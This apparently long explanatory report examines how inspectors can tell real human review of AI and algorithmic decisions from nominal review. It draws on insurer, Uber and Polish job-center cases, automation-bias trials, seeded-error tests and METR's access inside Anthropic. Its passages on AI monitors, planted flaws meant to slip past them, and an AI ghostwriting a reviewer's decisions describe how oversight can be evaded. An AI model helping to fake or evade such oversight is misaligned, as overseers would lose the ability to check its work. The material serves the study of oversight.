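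Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated this claim for the health news site STAT in a series collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. They obtained internal documents that set a target for case managers, the staff who assemble a patient's records and recommend whether to continue care. Case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the system's predictions in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the system predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

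Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several performance measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients' care or judge employees on it alone.

If the former employees are right, much of this was powerless review, because a case manager could read the records carefully, conclude that a patient needed another week, and still be under pressure to meet the predicted date. Review at the next level up may have been perfunctory. In 2021, staff complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaint and trained physicians to read everything.

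Reading the patients' files could have exposed part of the problem. Before STAT published its first article on nH Predict, federal inspectors had examined private Medicare insurers' denials from 2019 and found that the insurers repeatedly went beyond Medicare's rules. But an inspector who finds a wrong denial in a file can't tell whether the physician skipped the notes, misjudged the patient or followed the prediction. The target was in documents about employees' performance, which don't belong in a patient's file.

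Appeals provide further evidence. For requests processed in June 2024, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite this federal finding in a letter to the company.

The 99.7 percent figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose the insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100, and nearly all 100 appeals succeed. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the 900 that nobody appealed. Some appeals may also succeed because the patient's doctor sends records that the first reviewer never had. And the figure concerns admissions, whereas the main dispute about nH Predict is over when to end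 a stay. Even so, if the company reverses almost every denial that patients appeal, its first review does not seem to be catching many errors.

The senators also asked how many people review these requests, how many of them are doctors and how many requests the company processes. With those numbers, they could estimate each reviewer's workload, as ProPublica did for Cigna.

#### The lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the case now depends largely on whether the human review was real. The judge let two contract claims proceed because the insurer's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to the care of the patients named in the suit, but the court refused.

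In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the development and use of nH Predict, on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who make recommendations about care (*Order*, 2026). It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs will therefore see how UnitedHealth rewarded its reviewers, which an inspector can't learn from patients' files, but they will have less evidence on how accurate the predictions were.

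In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. The case was still pending in late September, when Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) responded to social media posts that presented the three-year-old allegations as breaking news.

### Uber's two-person reviews

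Uber used software to detect possible driver fraud, and some of the drivers it flagged lost their accounts. A group of them sued in Amsterdam, arguing that a machine had made the decision. Uber answered that a specialized team investigated each signal from the software and that two employees had to agree to close an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

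The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. It found that the human reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling the same way.

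WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the judgments, contradicts this account and says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. But it also notes that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom Uber's team had contacted and heard before making a final decision, which would help to explain why the appeal court was not persuaded.

The two courts considered the same procedure and reached opposite conclusions. An inspector who checked each closed account for two employees' names would have been in much the same position as the district court. A harder test would have been to ask Uber for ten cases in which the team had spoken to a driver or overruled the software. If Uber could not produce them, it would have little evidence that its employees had made a difference. That would not prove that the employees never looked at a driver's data, or show whether the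 review was fabricated or perfunctory.

Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day. In a new collective claim, WIE International, a Dutch foundation, argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention.

### Job centers in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centers used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a category if they thought the computer was wrong, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

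The labor ministry collected this figure itself, so no leak was needed. Campaigners attributed it partly to a lack of time and fear of supervisors, which would make the review powerless, and to a belief that the computer was objective, which could make it perfunctory. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

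An inspector reading one person's file would have seen a category and the name of the staff member who accepted it. Only the totals show that staff accepted the computer's category 994 times in 1,000. Even the totals don't rule out that staff rarely changed the category because the computer was rarely wrong.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

The same doubt applies to AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Many ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

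A high approval rate can also be the correct response to a good system. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running a test or opening a file, and a careful programmer should approve it. If 93 percent of the requests deserved approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 percent, but so would a reviewer who refused the wrong 7 percent.

Many users stop answering an agent's individual requests for approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. A log of approvals would make the experienced users look less careful. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step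 to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be better or worse oversight, depending on what they miss.

Anthropic's and Poland's figures can't show whether the reviewers were careless, because nobody recorded which requests or categories were wrong. Experiments can show this because the researchers choose the errors themselves.

### When an attentive reviewer misses the error

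In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. Every mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
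|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the supposed AI's suggestions were incorrect. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups did about equally well, so an inspector who looked only at those cases would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

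A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training solves the problem. It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

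The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there would have been about 28 points.

Both experiments were small, and their participants knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The errors were also far more common than in a good AI system today. Rarer errors would mislead reviewers less often, but each one might be harder to catch, because reviewers who have seen the AI succeed many times have less reason to doubt it.

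The participants opened and examined the cases and had full authority to reject the advice, unlike some of the auditors with false sign-offs, who signed blank forms. If they had been reviewing prescription renewals in Utah, their log would have contained plausible review times, complete notes and a real decision for each patient. Dr. Lee could work just as conscientiously, leave an equally good record and still approve a dangerous renewal because the AI had described it as safe.

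### What exposed the four cases

| Case | First evidence that the review was weak | Evidence that followed | What reading the case files could have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Leaked spreadsheet with timing data, former staff | Lawsuits | Little without the totals for each doctor |
| UnitedHealth | Leaked documents, current and former staff | Lawsuit, appeal statistics | Wrong denials, but not the target behind them |
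| Uber | Drivers' lawsuit | Appeal ruling | Little, unless the inspector asked for examples of real intervention |
| Polish job centers | Official statistics on how often staff changed a category | Campaigners' research | Almost nothing from one file |

Leaks exposed two of the four cases, a lawsuit exposed one, and official statistics exposed one. Timing data was decisive only at Cigna, and reporters had it only because of a leak. Lawsuits played some part in three cases, but at Cigna and UnitedHealth they came after the press reports. Routine inspection exposed none of the four cases. The federal inspectors who reread insurers' denials came closest, because they found wrong decisions, but they did not find out how the reviewers had worked.

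The number of these cases can't show how common nominal oversight is or which detection method works best, because they are not a random sample. They come from large organizations with many employees who could talk to a reporter, and they mostly concern people who lost money, care or work and had a reason to complain. As with altered audit files, the crudest cases are probably the most likely to come to light.

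Routine inspections may be missing from the count only because inspectors were not looking for this problem. Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade when a ProPublica reporter described it to Maryland's insurance regulator, whose officials said it raised "some red flags".

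## Tests that separate real review from nominal review

An inspector can test for nominal oversight by reading reviewers' recorded reasons, measuring how long each decision took, calculating the override rate, interviewing the reviewers, repeating some of their reviews, or planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The cost rises roughly in that order.

Auditors face a similar choice when they test whether a client's managers really review the company's figures. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB warns that checking for a manager's sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Its standard for auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*, ranks four tests by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, reading documents, and repeating the check, which auditors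 call re-performance.

Two imaginary physicians show what each check can detect. Suppose that 2 percent of the renewals the AI sends for approval are wrong. Dr. Lee reads every case and rejects 90 percent of the wrong renewals and 0.5 percent of the correct ones. Dr. Novak reads none of them and rejects about 2.3 percent at random to look careful.

### Recorded reasons and proof drills

Reading a note takes a minute or two and shows whether the record contains a reason that fits the patient. This exposes absent review when there is no entry, and fabricated review when someone has pasted the same text into every case. It exposes powerless review only if the reviewer is willing to write that they approved the case without being able to see, for example, the patient's other prescriptions. It is a poor test for perfunctory review now that an AI can draft the notes.

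*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they can't simply copy it. But guessing works well when nearly every case deserves the same answer. Dr. Novak could write "renew" every time and be right in 98 percent of cases.

Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a broader test of records in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, an organization takes one recent case that an AI influenced and tries to reconstruct it from its records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses. An outsider should be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end, and it has to show:

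- what the AI received and produced, what people changed and what happened next, all with times
- which model version, instructions and settings were in use, and who approved important changes to them
- which inputs mattered most and where they came from
- who was responsible for the review, what checks took place and what the organization changed afterward

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a gap that the organization should fix and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. A clinic that kept only "Dr. Lee, approved, 10:42" would fail. But if the clinic's software saved everything, Dr. Novak's cases would pass as easily as Dr. Lee's, because the drill tests whether evidence exists, not whether the reviewer catches errors.

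One case is also a small sample. A clinic that can reconstruct only 90 percent of its cases will pass a drill on one random case 90 percent of the time, but it will pass all of 20 such drills only 12 percent of the time. The inspector should choose the cases, since a clinic that chooses its own can prepare a good one.

### Time per decision

Review times are very easy to collect if the system logs them. They are most useful when compared with a minimum, which a regulator could set by timing a few careful physicians on similar renewals. If the fastest physician needs 40 seconds, a median of six seconds is evidence of perfunctory review. If one account approves cases at two clinics at the same moment, the review was probably fabricated.

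Timing can also show that reviewers are powerless to review properly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. A physician who must clear 400 renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. If a careful reading takes two minutes, the clinic has made it impossible to review them all properly.

A review can also come too late to prevent damage, however thorough it is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI companies rely on AI to review AI, divides the delay into three parts: from an AI agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a fix. A surge of warnings could lengthen the delay considerably.

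Long review times are weak evidence that anyone read the case, because a case can sit open unread. The clinic could also disable the "approve" button for the first 45 seconds, which would remove the suspiciously short times without making anyone read.

### The override rate

The override rate depends on three numbers. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

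override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Dr. Lee's rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 2.3 percent. Dr. Novak's rate is the same, although the two physicians protect patients very differently.

| Out of 1,000 renewals | Dr. Lee | Dr. Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals rejected | 18 | 0.5 |
| Correct renewals rejected | 4.9 | 22.4 |
| All rejections | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Wrong renewals approved | 2 | 19.5 |

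The override rate does expose a reviewer who approves everything. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion requires many cases, though. Dr. Lee would go 100 renewals without a rejection about 10 percent of the time, but would almost never go 1,000 without one.

An organization can meet any target for the override rate by telling its reviewers to reject more or fewer cases. A better check is to reread the cases they rejected. About 18 of Dr. Lee's 23 rejections would turn out to be right, compared with fewer than one of Dr. Novak's. In *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says it expects organizations to log overrides and the reasons for them, so an inspector could check the stated reason for each rejection. Rereading 23 renewals takes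 less than an hour.

Rereading the rejections can even give an estimate of the catch rate, if somebody has measured the AI's error rate:

d = override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ e

For Dr. Lee, 2.29 percent times 79 percent, divided by 2 percent, gives an estimate that she catches 90 percent of the errors. The weakest input is e, the error rate. Measuring an error rate of 2 percent to within one percentage point takes about 750 randomly chosen renewals. Even then, the true rate could be 3 percent, and Dr. Lee would be catching only 60 percent of the errors.

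### Interviews

An interview takes two people about an hour, and under AS 2201, asking people is not enough by itself to show that a check works. Interviews are still the best of the six methods for detecting powerless review, because reviewers know whether they can hold a renewal, whether they can see the patient's other prescriptions, and what happens to colleagues who reject too many renewals.

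An interview is harder to bluff through when the inspector asks about real cases. AS 2201 describes a "walkthrough", in which an auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking questions along the way. Dr. Lee could explain why a particular renewal looked dangerous, while Dr. Novak would struggle to explain a rejection made at random.

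Interviews can't measure what reviewers miss, because reviewers don't know what they missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults, so they felt confident while missing defects that gave no obvious sign of trouble. Reviewers like these could give honest, convincing interviews. An organization can also coach its reviewers, as KPMG did before PCAOB inspections.

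### Re-performance

In re-performance, the inspector reviews the case again and compares their own decision with the recorded one. The inspector should decide before seeing what the AI recommended or what the physician did, to avoid being swayed by either.

Suppose the inspector rereads 300 of each physician's approved renewals. Dr. Lee has already removed most of the errors, so only about 0.2 percent of Dr. Lee's approvals are wrong, and the inspector should find 0.6 missed errors on average. Dr. Novak's approvals are wrong as often as the AI is, so the inspector should find about 6.

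The test can still give the wrong result by chance. If three or more missed errors count as a failure, Dr. Lee would fail 2.4 percent of the time and Dr. Novak would pass 6 percent of the time. At two minutes per case, the test takes each physician ten hours.

The calculation assumes the inspector is always right. An inspector who wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of correct renewals, as Dr. Lee does, would wrongly report about 1.5 errors in 300 cases. That is more than twice the number of real errors Dr. Lee missed, so a second person should check every disagreement before anyone fails.

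Re-performance can reveal failures caused by any of the four kinds of nominal oversight, because all of them let errors through, but it can't show which kind is responsible. It also works badly when the AI rarely makes mistakes. The table compares the original example with one in which the AI is ten times more accurate, assuming Dr. Lee is just as careful and Dr. Novak again matches Dr. Lee's override rate.

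| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate of both physicians | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Missed errors in 300 approvals, Dr. Lee | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Missed errors in 300 approvals, Dr. Novak | 6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that Dr. Novak passes | 6% | 98% |
| Approvals to reread to bring that chance back to about 6% | 300 | 3,000 |

With the better AI, the inspector would need 100 hours per physician for a test as reliable as the original. If the inspector used fewer, a clinic could pass by buying an accurate AI and letting Dr. Novak approve its work without reading it. Auditors face the same problem, and the PCAOB told them in a 2013 alert not to infer that a company's control works just because their other tests found no errors in the accounts.

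The sample should also cover every kind of decision in which a reviewer left the AI's output unchanged. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at candidates the software had scored low. An inspector who reread only the successful applications would miss the weakest reviews.

#### Waiting for errors to surface

An easier alternative is to wait for mistakes to emerge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects, such as bugs and security holes, in work their AI systems produce. For each piece of work, the companies would record whether a person reviewed it, how much an AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were, and whether the defects emerged during the review, after it, or once the work was in use.

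This approach overstates reviewers' catch rates if some errors never surface. Suppose half the errors that physicians miss are eventually discovered. Out of 1,000 renewals, Dr. Lee's record would show 18 errors caught and one missed, a catch rate of 95 percent instead of the true 90. Dr. Novak's record would show about 10 missed and almost none caught, so the method would still distinguish the two. But a clinic could improve its figures by not looking for errors after the review.

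### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the inspector places among the real cases. Because the inspector supplies the errors, the number needed for the test doesn't increase as the AI improves. Out of 20 seeded errors, Dr. Lee should catch about 18 on average and Dr. Novak about 0.5. If the pass mark is 10, the chance of a wrong verdict on either physician is less than one in a million.

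Mediocre reviewers are harder to judge. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, Dr. Lee would fail about 1 percent of the time, but a physician who catches only 60 percent of errors would pass 13 percent of the time. With 100 seeded errors and a pass mark of 75, the chance of Dr. Lee failing and the chance of the weaker physician passing are both well below 1 percent.

Seeded errors are the best of these checks for detecting perfunctory review. They can also detect powerless review if the inspector counts only the errors that the reviewer stopped. If Dr. Lee recognizes a dangerous drug combination but cannot hold the renewal, the seeded case goes through, and an interview can then establish why.

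Fabricated review can pass the test. A capable assistant using Dr. Novak's account may catch 19 out of 20 errors, and so may another AI system if Dr. Novak pastes every case into it and copies its answers. Patients would be safer than with random rejections, but Dr. Novak, whose name is in the record, would not be overseeing anything.

A reviewer can also catch every seeded error by rejecting every case, and one who rejects half of all renewals can catch half the seeded errors without reading any cases. The inspector therefore has to check the override rate too.

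#### What airports have learned

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was an added picture. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

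In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these false images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to measure a screener's skill. On their reliability scale, 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation in screeners' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is error.

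On average, reaching 0.7, the minimum for a rough comparison, took 125 false images per screener in a half-year. Reaching 0.8, which the researchers recommend when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, took 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Physicians might need more or fewer, because the number depends on how much they differ from one another. Twenty seeded errors are enough in the example only because Dr. Lee and Dr. Novak differ so much.

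The test became less informative over the four years. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, as more screeners scored close to the maximum. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

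Scores on the false images helped predict how screeners would handle real objects. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found the item 79 percent of the time. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding it, which would raise a 79 percent chance to about 85 percent. But screeners found a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent does not mean a screener would find 90 percent of real threats.

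Screeners might score higher on false images because those images look artificial. To test this, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from a threat image projection system. In about one image in six, the false item lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. The researchers estimated that this flaw raised the detection rate for those images by 6.5 percentage points, but raised the overall rate by only about 1 point because most images did not have it.

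The choice of bags mattered much more. The system often placed threats in simple bags or among loose items in a tray, where they were easy to see. Without the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. For prescription renewals, the equivalent mistake would be to seed only obvious errors, such as a dose 100 times too high, and conclude that the physician would also notice a subtle drug interaction.

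American airports had trouble keeping covert tests of screeners secret. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how an outside contractor repeated tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, and early results suggested that the local tests had not stayed covert. Officials at 7 of 10 airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize.

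The data on false images were also incomplete, because nearly 14 percent of airports submitted none in fiscal year 2013. GAO reviewed the covert tests again in a later report, also titled *Aviation Security*, and found that the responsible agency had taken steps to improve them.

#### Seeding errors without harming patients

A test of Dr. Lee's reviews must not lead to a real patient getting a dangerous prescription. The safest design uses fictional patients and software that stops their prescriptions from reaching the pharmacy even if Dr. Lee approves them. Changing details in a real patient's case is riskier because Dr. Lee might act on the false information. If the inspector changes them anyway, Dr. Lee should see the case again with the true details before deciding, as airport screeners do.

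Dr. Lee should also learn quickly whether a rejected case was a test. Otherwise, the clinic might waste time contacting a patient who doesn't exist. Worse, Dr. Lee might start to assume that anything alarming is a test. Buser and colleagues note the opposite risk at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false item.

The number of seeded errors is a compromise. At the European airport's rate of 2.9 percent, the first 250 renewals in a Utah pilot would include about seven seeded errors, and reaching 100 for one physician would take about 3,400 renewals. Seeding 20 errors among the first 250 would give a quicker answer, but Dr. Lee would see four times as many seeded errors as real ones.

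That imbalance matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Seeding makes errors more common, which should keep reviewers alert and is one reason airports do it. But a good score shows how well Dr. Lee works while the seeding continues. It is weaker evidence of how well Dr. Lee would work if the clinic stopped seeding and only the real errors remained, about one in every 50 cases.

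### Doubts about any single metric

A reviewer or an organization can raise almost any score without improving oversight, especially once a regulator announces which score it will use. AS 2201 addresses part of this problem by requiring auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year, so that companies can't predict them. An inspector of human review of AI could plant errors one year and reread rejected cases the next.

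*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little effect. It recommends examining several signs together, including the quality of overrides, how often reviewers refer cases upward, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. None of these is decisive. A clinic with few near-miss reports, for example, may have few near misses or staff who are afraid to report them.

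Catching every seeded error would fulfill only part of the purpose of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways human oversight can reduce harm: a person can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Seeded errors test only whether a person catches errors. They don't show whether Dr. Lee could handle 200 renewals by hand on a day when the AI stopped working, or how many patients go without their medicine because of wrongful rejections.

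Test results also may not carry over well to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on AI oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, or for offering theory without data. Seeding errors into a physician's normal workload answers some of that criticism, but it tests only for errors that somebody thought of in advance, and the AI may make others.

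These objections are reasons to combine checks and set a minimum for each. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, suggests a similar rule for AI systems, which first excludes those that fail basic requirements and then compares the rest on several measures. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but its rule avoids a weakness of averages, which can give a middling grade to a clinic with flawless records and a physician who catches only 5 percent of seeded errors.

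In a program like Utah's, it would be sensible to start with every physician's logs, which take little effort to check, and then to reread a few dozen rejections and seed 20 errors for each physician. Dr. Novak would have to pass both of the last two checks. Rejecting more cases at random would catch more seeded errors, but almost all the extra rejections would be wrong.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI plant flaws in their AI agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. According to the proposal, as of November 2026 nobody had publicly shared a test of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what those monitors miss.

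## Who inspects, with what access and how much notice

Dr. Novak reads no renewals and rejects about 2 percent of them at random, and so would fail a test with seeded errors in an ordinary week. But if the clinic learns that the inspector will come in the second week of May, Dr. Novak could read every case that week, catch 90 percent of the wrong renewals, as Dr. Lee does, and then stop reading. The inspector would report a catch rate of 90 percent, although Dr. Novak would catch only about 2 percent the rest of the year.

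A test's result can also depend on who pays the inspector and what the inspector is allowed to see. Some of the best evidence on payment comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to undergo an outside audit every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit team needs four qualified people, may audit at most 15 plants a year and must get recertified every two years. No audit firm may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose their certification.

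The factories choose and pay the auditors, though. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. The regulator's review of the audits was mostly a formality. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, which was less than an honest one would have cost at most of them. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

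An inspector of human review of AI decisions could compare price and cost in the same way. If a contractor offers physician review of renewals for 50 cents each, and a careful reading takes two minutes, a physician who read carefully would bring in only $15 an hour, so the contractor's physicians are almost certainly not doing so.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

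- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 percent, but the visits were unannounced.
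- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of the other plants. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with an independent measurement under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at all the plants.

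| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings compared with repeat measurements | 0.30 standard deviations too low | Half to 70 percent of that gap gone |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Plants' actual pollution | Baseline for comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, many false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. A similar cluster could reveal invented results in AI oversight. Legion's AI in Utah passes its first phase with four disagreements and fails with five. If many such pilots ended with exactly four disagreements and almost none with five, a regulator should suspect that someone was manipulating the count.

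Auditors in the new system reported a larger share of the actual pollution, but the plants also polluted less. The two effects were about the same size, so the pollution levels in the audit reports may have barely changed. Independent measurements were needed to show that the audits had become more accurate and that air and water pollution had fallen.

The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Better inspection of AI review would probably also need someone ready to act on the results.

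### Which reform deserves the credit

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed other groups, such as plants that got unannounced repeat measurements but still hired their own auditors.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the same auditor reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. So the improvement did not come just from using better auditors, and the auditors' circumstances explain it better than their character or skill.

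Each change may have helped. A factory could no longer dismiss an auditor to get a better report or a lower price. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator decertified them, although they could also have taken the money without changing how they worked. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved the reports further in the second year, but that evidence comes from outside the randomized comparison. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

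The repeat measurements seem the hardest part to do without, because nobody can pay auditors for accuracy without measuring it. If each visit had an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten visits would have only an 11 percent chance of avoiding every check. Rotating inspectors is not enough by itself, since false reports were common under the old system even though it limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

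Repeat measurements worked partly because pollution varies too much for an auditor to guess the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. This is a seeded error, and it suits AI review better because a reviewer who guesses "approve" will usually be right.

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A second person can measure the true level of pollution or check whether a prescribed dose is wrong, but there is often no true value against which to check an evaluator's judgment about whether an AI company is managing its risks well.

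### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify that a company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the first such arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

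Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the most advanced ones, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. It also needs a company's permission to work inside it, which may matter more than money to an organization that exists to study these companies.

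METR's terms have changed quickly. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. Anthropic could still block publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact anything in it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report.

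A METR team with much wider access then studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and it held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The wider access gave METR better evidence, but this time Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, as METR's terms allowed, and lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

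METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

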